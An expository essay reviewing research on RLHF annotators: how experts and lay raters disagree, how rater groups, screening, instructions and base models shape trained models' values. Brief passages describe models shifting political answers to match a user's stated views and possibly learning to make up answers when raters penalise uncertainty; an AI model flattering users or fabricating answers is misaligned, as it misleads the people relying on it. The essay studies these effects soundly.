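| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
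| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every factor is below 0.40. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the figures to between 0.22 and 0.56, because it divides the last two terms of the formula by three. By the same calculation, averaging the scores of about 16 psychiatrists would raise the boundaries factor to 0.60.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. Scores for answers about suicide lay 0.598 points from the three raters' average, and those for self-harm 0.566, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The figure for hallucinations was slightly higher still, at 0.602. The differences between topics are small on a five-point scale, and each topic has only 36 answers. Stronger evidence for the claim is that seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or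 self-harm.

### A score below chance

The team also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the difference between two ratings of the same answer with the difference between two ratings drawn at random from the full set. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For boundaries, it was −0.203.

Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. Some psychiatrists did score higher than others overall, but the negative alpha doesn't show that A liked the answers C disliked. The intraclass correlation for the same factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together slightly. A constant gap between raters is enough to push alpha below zero. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, two ratings of the same answer never match,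 while two ratings drawn at random from the whole set match about half the time.

The actual scores were close to that. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, and A's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

### Three outlooks on one answer

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different idea of what a good answer does.

A puts safety first and generally passes an answer that avoids harm, even if it misses a chance to help. B wants to keep the person engaged, so a safe answer can still fail if it is so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. C stresses culture and circumstances. A chatbot has no information about how isolated its users are or what help they can get, so C wants it to state outright that it is an AI and not a professional.

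Suppose a man writes that he is drinking more, that hangovers are affecting his work and that his wife wants him to cut back. The chatbot answers warmly, suggests a few alcohol-free days a week and recommends seeing a doctor, but never mentions that it is an AI. A would probably give this answer a 4 for boundaries, because it isn't presented as therapy and it recommends professional help. C would give it a 2 because it doesn't remind the man that he is talking to an AI. B described no specific rule about disclaimers, but B's scores for boundaries were closely correlated with B's scores for empathy (0.90), so B might give this warm answer a 4.

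The example is invented, but the gap between A and C is typical. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4 for boundaries.

The average in the example is 3.3. In the rubric, a 3 means the answer contains a partial disclaimer and is still a little too directive. None of the three psychiatrists would describe the answer that way. A model trained towards such averages might learn to add half-hearted disclaimers, which wouldn't satisfy C any better and could put off the people B worries about.

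Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't remove this disagreement, but their rubric probably caused some of it. An answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states its role and recommends professional care. The answer about drinking matches half of each description, because it has no disclaimer but does recommend professional care. If the disclaimer and the referral were scored separately, A and C could agree on what the answer contains. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, which is a value judgment.

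The harm scores also match the three outlooks less closely than the interviews suggest. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the most potential harm, but a 5 in their rubric means no foreseeable harm. Unless C read the scale backwards, C saw the least harm and B the most.

### What three raters can establish

Jafari's team call their result an existence proof, meaning that experts can disagree this much, not that they usually do. Only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, so the effect of A's school of thought can't be separated from that of A's personal habits. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. They rated each answer once, so some of the disagreement may arise because the same psychiatrist would have scored an answer differently a week later.

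The psychiatrists also gave scores, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons. A rater who scores everything two points lower than a colleague may still prefer the same answer in every pair. If B's scores for boundaries were spread about as widely as A's, differences between the three psychiatrists' average scores account for roughly two-thirds of the variation on that factor, and removing them would raise the intraclass correlation from 0.087 to about 0.26. Comparisons would hide much of the disagreement about boundaries, though agreement would still be poor. Differences in strictness have their full effect when a developer needs each answer judged on its own, as in rubric grading or training a filter for unsafe text.

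Finally, the prompts were synthetic and the psychiatrists saw one message and one reply. B pointed out that raters have to imagine the person receiving the answer and may imagine different people. Two psychiatrists with the same values could then disagree because one pictured a lonely teenager and the other a man with a supportive family.

Evidence from a much larger panel supports this explanation. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13% both when nothing was uncertain and when the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most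 of the variation remains unexplained.

### Panels that agree more

Overall, the HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of their verdicts were "met", random voting at that rate would have produced disagreement on about 35%. Their agreement beyond chance is therefore roughly 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some companies report higher figures. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance was desirable. These percentages include agreement by chance, and OpenAI doesn't report the share of answers that clinicians found desirable, which is needed to correct for it. If they found half the answers desirable, agreement beyond chance was between 0.42 and 0.54. If they found 80% desirable, it was between 0.09 and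 0.28, no better than among Jafari's psychiatrists.

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians review each of 30 simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots. At least two of the three agreed on 612 of 658 judgements (93%). This figure also calls for caution, because with four possible answers, at least two of three people guessing at random would agree 62% of the time.

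The best evidence of high agreement comes from the mental health company Spring Health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six of the company's clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with at most 0.21 for any factor in the psychiatrists' study. All three clinicians gave the same rating only 75% of the time, though. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

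These clinicians worked for one employer, trained on the same form of 30 specific items and received feedback between batches. The people who wrote the form had also settled some questions of value in advance. On the form, a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI counts as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm, so A and C would have had little room to argue about the answer to the man who drinks, and the people writing the form would have had that disagreement instead.

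Experts also tend to agree more on concrete questions, such as whether a chatbot asked about a suicide plan, than on matters of degree, such as how serious a risk is. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of clinicians agreed on 89% of rubric items about chatbot conversations involving risks such as suicide and domestic violence. They agreed 66% of the time on how severe a simulated patient's suicide risk was.

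### Copying one expert at a time

If experts differ, a developer might try to train a model to follow one of them. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, predict the exact scores that each of nine experts had given to business proposals based on patents. Three of the experts were in language technology and six were from the IT industry.

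Without any information about the expert, the model matched one person's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The researchers then tried giving it examples, training it further on the expert's scores, and editing its parameters directly. With the best method for each expert, the model matched between 23% and 46% of the scores. Some experts' standards were evidently much closer to the model's own than others were, so the same amount of training would capture some people's standards much better than others'.

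Lin's team also asked the experts to write down their criteria. Adding these to the direct edits raised accuracy for one expert, made no difference for another and lowered it for the other seven, by as much as 13 percentage points. One explanation is that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words. Another is that they wrote the criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising. But the team tested the criteria with only one editing method on one small model, and a stronger model might make better use of the same text.

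Experts scored some proposals again about three months later. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% went up by a point and 25% went down by a point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. If the pattern holds more widely, a model that perfectly copied an expert's scores would often disagree with that expert about three months later.

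The model did best on technical validity, market size and specificity, with average accuracies of 33% to 36%. It stayed below 10% on competitive advantage, innovativeness and whether a proposal met a real need. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the harder dimensions requiring outside knowledge and value judgements, which the proposal's text doesn't supply. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because estimating it also takes outside knowledge. The 4% accuracy on innovativeness is worse than guessing on any ordinary rating scale, so the model was probably scoring consistently too high or too low. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the model's greater difficulty with value-laden dimensions came from the value judgements.

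### Choosing individuals

Recruiters who select by credentials would have struggled to predict how the psychiatrists would split. A and C, who were furthest apart on boundaries, both specialise in children and adolescents, while B, who treats adults, was closer to A. If a developer had accepted any answer scoring at least 3 for boundaries, all 360 answers would have passed with A as the only rater, and at most 28 with C.

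Neither Jafari's team nor Lin's included lay raters, so they can't show whether two psychiatrists differ more than a psychiatrist and a patient do. The HealthBench analysis also suggests that differences between individual experts can be small. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, though allowing each physician's strictness to vary by criterion explained several percentage points more. Which individuals a developer hires matters less when many physicians answer narrow yes-or-no questions than when three people answer a broad question about what a chatbot should be, where the choice can matter a great deal.

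Suppose a third of a profession insists on explicit disclaimers, as C does, and the rest don't. If a developer picks three members at random and follows the majority, the labels will reflect the strict view 26% of the time, compared with about 3% for a panel of 31. If the developer instead hires people who agree with its lead clinician, the result depends mostly on who that clinician is. A large random panel makes the result depend much less on chance, but under majority rule the strict third has almost no influence on the labels.

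## Does the choice of annotators change the trained model?

Psychiatrists can score the same answers very differently, and trained writers often reject prose that other readers like. These differences affect users only if they change the trained model. Researchers can test this by tuning copies of one model on different people's ratings and keeping everything else the same. In 2023, Casper and colleagues cited no such experiment on political views, but there is now one on demographic groups.

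### The same models, tuned on different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five prompts related to gender, along with a chatbot's answers, and rated every answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came from an "uncensored" model, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the answers expressed different values.

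Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'. These figures come from odds ratios. The ratings themselves differed by less, although the paper describes them as 18% lower or 44% higher.

For each comparison, the researchers then took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and used direct preference optimization to tune a separate copy of each of seven models on each group's ratings. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' new answers. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored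 4.7 points higher than models tuned on Black participants' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than models tuned on men's ratings.

All three differences are statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than it would be from seven independent models. Each model learned from the same two sets of ratings, so an oddity in one set would affect all seven. The sets were also small. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the White set was no larger. Tuning models on two random halves of one group would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

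In all three comparisons, the group that rated more strictly produced the model that scored better. Women rated responses as more toxic, and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic. Liberals and White participants rated responses as less emotionally aware, and the models trained on their ratings showed more emotional awareness. Perhaps training corrects less when annotators are already content with most answers. If so, the experiment shows that annotators' strictness affects the model, but it provides less evidence about other differences in their values.

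The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with two human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 answers. If it rates emotional awareness more like liberal and White raters do, models tuned on their ratings would score higher for that reason alone. The gap would still show that the ratings changed the models, but not that one group's model was better.

### Groups compared with technical choices

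Ali and colleagues also varied the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training algorithm. Their toxicity results can all be compared directly with the difference between women's and men's ratings.

| What changed in training | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
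| Direct preference optimization instead of GRPO, another training algorithm | 0.139 |
| Every rating kept instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

The researchers conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than demographics. To support this, they compare gaps of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points for the rater groups with relative improvements of 22% for the rating scale and 53% for keeping every rating, but percentage points and relative improvements aren't comparable. Measured the same way, the rating scale has about as large an effect as the raters' group. The handling of disagreement and the algorithm clearly have larger effects.

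Keeping every rating may reduce toxicity more partly because it provides more data. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping all their ratings leaves roughly three times as many examples as a majority vote. Only about 15% of answers had unanimous ratings, which may explain why training on those answers alone hardly reduced toxicity. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer and worked almost as well as keeping them all (a reduction of 0.229 compared with 0.242). Using one rater's label for each answer reduced toxicity by only 0.146. Unlike a single rater's label, an average preserves some information about how much the raters disagreed.

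The raters in this experiment differed in gender, politics and ethnicity, but not in expertise. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains the same model once on experts' labels and once on lay people's. MultiPref's data would allow one, because two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. Researchers could train a separate reward model on each of the four sets of labels and check whether an expert model differs more from a crowdworker model than the two expert models differ from each other.

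Until someone does this, the demographic results are only a rough guide to the effect of expertise. That effect could be much larger where experts and lay people disagree sharply, as the trained writers and other readers did on AI-written fiction, and close to zero where they mostly pick the same answers.

### Annotators who had no part in the training

The best evidence that the choice of annotators matters little comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues asked their second, unscreened group of annotators, who hadn't helped train the model, to compare its answers with those of GPT-3, the untuned model it was built from. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the screened contractors did.

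The researchers also divided their own labelers, apparently the screened team, into five groups. They trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labelers in the group left out, so the models had evidently learned more than the tastes of particular individuals.

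Neither test was likely to find a difference in values. GPT-3 was easy to improve on, and the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story ideas, while InstructGPT began telling the story, which people would prefer whatever their politics. The contractors also marked answers that expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but these seem to have been too rare for the researchers to use in comparing the models.

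The second test split one team into five groups of about eight people. If the whole team shared a bias, every group would have it, and a reward model trained on four groups would predict the fifth group's preferences well. The test can therefore detect personal quirks, but not a bias that everyone shares because the screening test selected for it.

Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping labels from low-agreement annotators didn't improve the reward model. This is also weak evidence, because people's values rarely determine which summary of a Reddit post they think is better.

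### How an average can hide a shift

When few of the items in a test are contested, an average over all of them can hide a large difference. Let $c$ be the share of contested items. The overall difference between two groups of annotators is

$$\Delta = c\,\Delta_{\text{contested}} + (1-c)\,\Delta_{\text{other}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{contested}}$ is the difference on contested items and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the difference on the rest.

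Suppose 5% of prompts are contested. On the other 95%, the annotators who trained the model and a group of outsiders both prefer the tuned model's answers 86% of the time. On the contested prompts, the annotators prefer its answers 90% of the time and the outsiders only 30%. Overall, the annotators prefer the tuned model 86.2% of the time and the outsiders 83.2%. A 60-point gap on contested prompts is therefore only a 3-point gap overall, the same size as the margin of error that Ouyang's team give for their 85%.

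The reward models' loss of 2.8 points on the group left out could likewise be a small loss on every kind of prompt, or a loss of 28 points on a tenth of prompts and none on the rest. The second possibility is unlikely here because the groups were split at random, but that reason would not apply to a comparison between screened contractors and the general public. To find out whether a model suits people outside the annotator group on contested questions, a developer has to select those questions and report the results on them separately. Ouyang and colleagues also call for more work on inputs where people disagree about the right behaviour.

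### Which judgements get through

A preference that annotators show on nearly every item is easy to see in the trained model, and it can get there against the developer's wishes. OpenAI's blog post *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* reports that Ziegler and colleagues' model copied whole sentences into its news summaries because annotators preferred them, though the researchers had asked only for accuracy.

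Many individual labels have less influence on the trained model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model before and after it was trained on about 160,000 of Anthropic's preference labels. Before this training, the model scored the annotator's chosen answer above the rejected one in 57% of pairs. Afterwards it did so in 74%, and favoured the rejected answer in the other 26%. In 8% of all pairs, it had agreed with the annotator before this training but disagreed afterwards.

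Training changed what the reward model rewarded. With other features held equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. To see which labels the model had failed to learn, Revel's team had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those the reward model got wrong both times.

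Some of the labels that the reward model did not learn were probably mistakes or close calls, and others may have recorded an unusual but considered view. A reward model tends to learn tendencies shared across the whole pool of annotators, but not one annotator's unusual judgements. A filter that moves all annotators in the same direction is therefore a bigger concern for developers than hiring one eccentric annotator. This reward model had only 435 million parameters, and a larger one might learn more of the unusual labels.

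### OpenAI's early models and American opinion polls

Evidence from released models is less direct, because outsiders know little about who trained them. Santurkar and colleagues measured how closely the models' answers to 1,498 poll questions matched the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer option. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. The similarity between a model and a group is

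$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W_q}{N_q-1}\right)$$

$Q$ is the set of questions and $N_q$ is the number of options for question $q$. $W_q$ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and the group's. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. Mistaking "a great deal" for "a fair amount" therefore counts less than mistaking it for "not at all". If the two distributions match exactly, the similarity is 1.

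Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on a question with four options. A model that reverses these percentages has a distance of 1 and a similarity of 0.67. A model that always gives the group's most popular answer also gets 0.67. One that spreads its answers evenly, as random guessing would, gets 0.83.

A model can thus score high because it spreads its probability across the options. The smallest model in the study, with 350 million parameters, matched people at every level of education better than davinci, an untuned model 500 times its size. Text-davinci-003, the newest model tested, put more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions, which would lower its similarity to almost any group. Comparing one model's scores across groups is therefore more useful than comparing scores across models.

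| Model | Training after the base model | No high-school diploma | Postgraduate | Conservative | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | none | 0.801 | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-001 | supervised | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.707 | 0.715 |
| text-davinci-002 | supervised | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| text-davinci-003 | reinforcement learning | 0.684 | 0.716 | 0.683 | 0.721 |

Davinci's answers were closer to those of people without a high-school diploma than to those of postgraduates, and the reverse was true for text-davinci-003. The reversal also appeared when the researchers shuffled the answer options. In that test, davinci scored 0.810 for people without a diploma and 0.784 for postgraduates, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.664 and 0.703. The political gap grew from almost nothing to 0.038. These differences are small, but they are averages over all the questions, so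 they could be much larger on some topics.

Much of the change came before reinforcement learning. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 against a reward model, whereas text-davinci-002 learned by imitating human-written answers and highly rated model outputs. Nearly three quarters of the educational shift and about half of the political shift were already present in text-davinci-002, so preference labels and the reward model do not explain the whole skew.

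Annotators could have caused the earlier part of the change, since people wrote the example answers and rated the samples. But OpenAI also changed the base model, building text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002. The change from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is better evidence of what reinforcement learning did, because the later model is an improved version of the earlier one. Between those two models, the gap between postgraduates and people without a diploma widened by 0.016, and the gap between liberals and conservatives widened by 0.019.

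Tuning narrowed the gap between how well OpenAI's models matched younger and older people, even though nobody in the InstructGPT survey was 65 or older. Davinci, the untuned model, already matched older people worst. It matched people aged 18–29 better than those aged 65 or older by 0.025, while text-davinci-003 did so by only 0.002. With shuffled options, the gap fell from 0.031 to 0.017. If models simply took on the views of groups like their annotators, tuning should have widened the gap. The groups that the tuned models matched best resembled the contractors in education, but not in age.

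### Newer models change with the question

Measurements on newer models cast doubt on whether a model has a single political position to explain. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note that earlier audits, including some from 2025, often found left-liberal leanings. They tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, varying the wording of the questions.

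Some pairs of questions differed only in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" versus "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. Across all ten models, answers to the two wordings differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The difference was 1.14 points when the paired questions were built on opposing assumptions, though the models may simply have been agreeing with the assumption in each question.

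The models also gave more liberal answers when a short biography identified the user as liberal, and more conservative answers when it identified the user as conservative. The user's stated politics had a much larger effect than their race, gender, age or education.

A shift of 0.74 points is nearly a fifth of the range of a five-point scale, while the group differences in Santurkar's study are a few hundredths of the range of its measure. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the comparison suggests that wording could easily outweigh a small skew. A developer who compares two models trained by different annotators should therefore ask each question in several wordings and average the results.

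The adaptation may come partly from annotators, if they reward answers that agree with the person asking. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't design their experiment to test it. They also didn't measure whether current models match educated people's views better than other people's, so Santurkar's finding about education is evidence only about the older models it tested.

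### Values from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it has trained on a great deal of text before it learns from any annotator. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored individual words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

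One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom". Across the ten models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The researchers found the same difference in versions of Llama and Gemma that had received no human feedback. The difference was hard to remove when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

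The same annotators can therefore produce models with different values. A gap between a model's views and the public's doesn't by itself show that the annotators were unrepresentative, because the base model may already have had the gap. But the choice of base model accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how the ten reward models ranked words. The rest could come from preference data and other influences. One-word answers are also a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" may have little effect on advice about paracetamol and wine.

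### Example answers and pairs that express the same values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how models' views change during training. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, to versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models at many points in training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

The models' answers changed quickly when they were trained to imitate example answers. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, that probability hardly rose, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which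 tends to be neutral on such questions. A model can therefore take on values from another developer's annotators and rules without being trained on any of their preference labels.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training then does little to change these values, but their figures are more mixed. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.01 with direct preference optimization, by 0.20 with PPO (the algorithm used for InstructGPT), and by 0.27 with a third method. The last two changes are larger than the 0.15 change from the Alpaca examples.

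The researchers attribute the small changes to the training data. In standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar positions, so a model learns little about values from comparing them. When the researchers built a synthetic dataset in which the two answers took different positions, preference training did change the models' views.

Annotators can pass on their values only if they are choosing between answers that differ in values. If both answers about the wine urge caution, a cautious pharmacist and a permissive one may pick the same answer because it is clearer. The effect of a skewed pool of annotators therefore depends partly on which pairs of answers developers show them. This may help explain why the choice of raters made a measurable difference for Ali and colleagues, whose chatbot had answered from opposing points of view.

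### Instructions, written policies and accuracy

Developers tell annotators what to look for, so labels don't simply reflect the annotators' own preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested the effect of such teaching on a simple delivery task. People learned a rule for comparing two stretches of behaviour, practised it with feedback and then judged 50 pairs. Some learned to compare regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. With a learning method that assumes people judge by regret, this group's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than a control group's labels did. Teaching annotators how to judge can therefore change what a system learns from them, though a delivery task has little in common with political questions.

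InstructGPT is closer to an ordinary chatbot. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Different annotators given the same instructions might therefore have produced the same fault.

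It is difficult to attribute the political skew of OpenAI's later models to its screening test, because the same researchers also wrote the annotators' instructions. The prompts also reflected the company's networks to some extent, because OpenAI employees were the first people on the waiting list for access to its models. To separate the effects of screening and instructions, a developer would have to give the same instructions to screened and unscreened annotators, and different instructions to annotators from the same pool.

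Developers can also bypass annotators' opinions with written policies. If a developer trains a model to follow a policy of neutrality on abortion, the model may give much the same answers whether its annotators are liberal or conservative. Its apparent values then come mostly from the people who wrote the policy.

Training for accuracy could produce an educational skew even if hiring were unbiased. Some poll questions depend partly on knowledge, and if more educated people know more about a subject, a model will match them better as it becomes more accurate. A skew that came only from accuracy should be largest on these questions and disappear on questions of taste or religious commitment. Santurkar and colleagues found that the educational groups text-davinci-003 matched best were fairly consistent across 23 topics, including science, religion and personal finance. Accuracy is therefore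 unlikely to explain the whole skew, but the finding doesn't show whether the rest came from the annotators, their instructions or the example answers.

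## When should expert judgement count for more?

Whether a developer should hire physicians, crowdworkers or a random sample of the public depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes three jobs for annotators: extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence about some fact, and deciding a question with authority as representatives of a population. Experts have a strong claim to the second job when the fact belongs to their field, but a credential counts for much less in the other two.

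### Extension, evidence and authority

An annotator who extends the designers' judgement tries to answer as they would. If the designers think a label is wrong, they can overrule it, because its only purpose was to match their views. Coyne puts InstructGPT mostly in this category.

An annotator who supplies evidence can be right when the designers are wrong, so designers would be irrational to ignore a pharmacist who corrects a dose. A representative sample of annotators can also supply evidence about a community's views, as a poll does.

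When annotators have authority, who they are matters more than whether they are right. Coyne compares a group of such annotators to a "mini-legislature", whose decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. A lone crowdworker lacks this authority, but a group might gain it if its members are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions.

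Each job calls for different hiring, checking and counting:

| Annotators' job | Whom to hire | How to check their work | How to combine their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' labels and with one another | Majority vote, treating disagreement as noise |
| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Compare them with one another | Majority vote is usually enough |
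| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Don't use agreement, either with the designers or with one another | Keep the percentages |
| Decide with authority | A random, representative sample | Don't use agreement here either | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The advice on checking facts is incomplete. Annotators can agree on a misconception, so a developer should also include questions with well-established answers.

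### One screening test, different jobs

Suppose a developer is hiring annotators to judge whether it is offensive for a chatbot to repeat slurs from popular songs. It rejects applicants who agree with its researchers on less than 75% of test items, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Of 100 applicants who are representative of the public, 40 find this offensive. The researchers don't, and the test has enough such items that all 40 fail.

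If the annotators' job is to extend the researchers' judgement, the test has worked. If their job is to show what the public thinks, the test has changed the estimate from 40% to zero. If they are supposed to decide the matter, the researchers have given the decision to people who already agree with them. On a question about a medicine, the same test is only as good as the researchers' answers, and it could exclude a pharmacist for correctly answering a question the researchers got wrong.

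The rule for counting votes can do similar damage. Even without screening, a majority vote would label the lyrics "not offensive", and the reward model would learn nothing about the 40%.

Coyne uses "self-defeat" to describe a process whose parts work against each other, and finds minor cases in two well-known projects. OpenAI treated candidates as sources of evidence by asking which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, but most of its test measured their agreement with the researchers. Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but also discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel.

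The criticism seems a little harsh on OpenAI. Coyne accepts that designers may want a model to follow an outside standard, such as a community's sense of what is offensive, and that annotators should then follow it too. OpenAI's researchers had something like that in mind. Their mistake was to check candidates' answers against their own instead of against those of the groups concerned.

A developer can also misdescribe the annotators' job in public. It might advertise that physicians decided how its chatbot handles suicidal users, after hiring only physicians who agreed with its lead clinician. Coyne warns that such claims can seem to shift responsibility for harm to the annotators while the company keeps control.

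### What experts catch

Experts are most useful where other people can't see the mistake, as with the summary errors that Casper and colleagues mention. Hiring more lay people helps only if each of them is right more often than wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem makes this precise. If $n$ people (an odd number) vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

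$$P_n=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $k$ is the number of people who vote correctly. At $p = 0.6$, it takes about 41 people to match one expert who is right 90% of the time. At $p = 0.4$, the majority of those 41 people is right only about 10% of the time, so a larger crowd makes things worse. Real annotators' errors are also rarely independent. One plausible sentence can mislead most of them in the same way, and then extra votes add little.

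Training on popular preferences may also reward confident mistakes. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that people who prefer short, simple answers to scientific questions may teach a model to give misleadingly simple ones. If they also dislike being told "I don't know", the model may learn to make up an answer. An expert who knows that a question is still open can reward an answer that reflects this uncertainty.

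This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence for it is thin. González Barman and colleagues mention that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, and ask whether feedback from a wider range of users played a part. We can't tell from those two figures, since OpenAI could have changed many other things between March and June.

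Another reason to hire experts is that professional norms can preserve lessons about harms an individual expert has never seen. A young doctor knows not to stop long-term steroids abruptly, even if none of their own patients has fallen ill that way. A lay annotator might find a warning about this fussy and rate the response lower. But a profession can also pass on attitudes that have little to do with its knowledge, and annotators who share those attitudes will reward responses that express them.

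### Risk and autonomy

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court had to separate medical knowledge from such attitudes. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't routinely tell diabetic women about this risk. The doctor thought serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that women who knew of the risk would choose a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. There were complications during the birth, and the baby was born with serious disabilities.

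The lower courts asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the doctor's silence, and found that it did. The UK Supreme Court ruled that this was the wrong test. Doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if they should know that this particular patient would. The judges reasoned that how much doctors tell their patients doesn't depend on medical learning, so deferring to professional opinion could mean approving differences in how much doctors respect their patients. Lady Hale, one of the judges, called the doctor's view of caesareans a value judgement.

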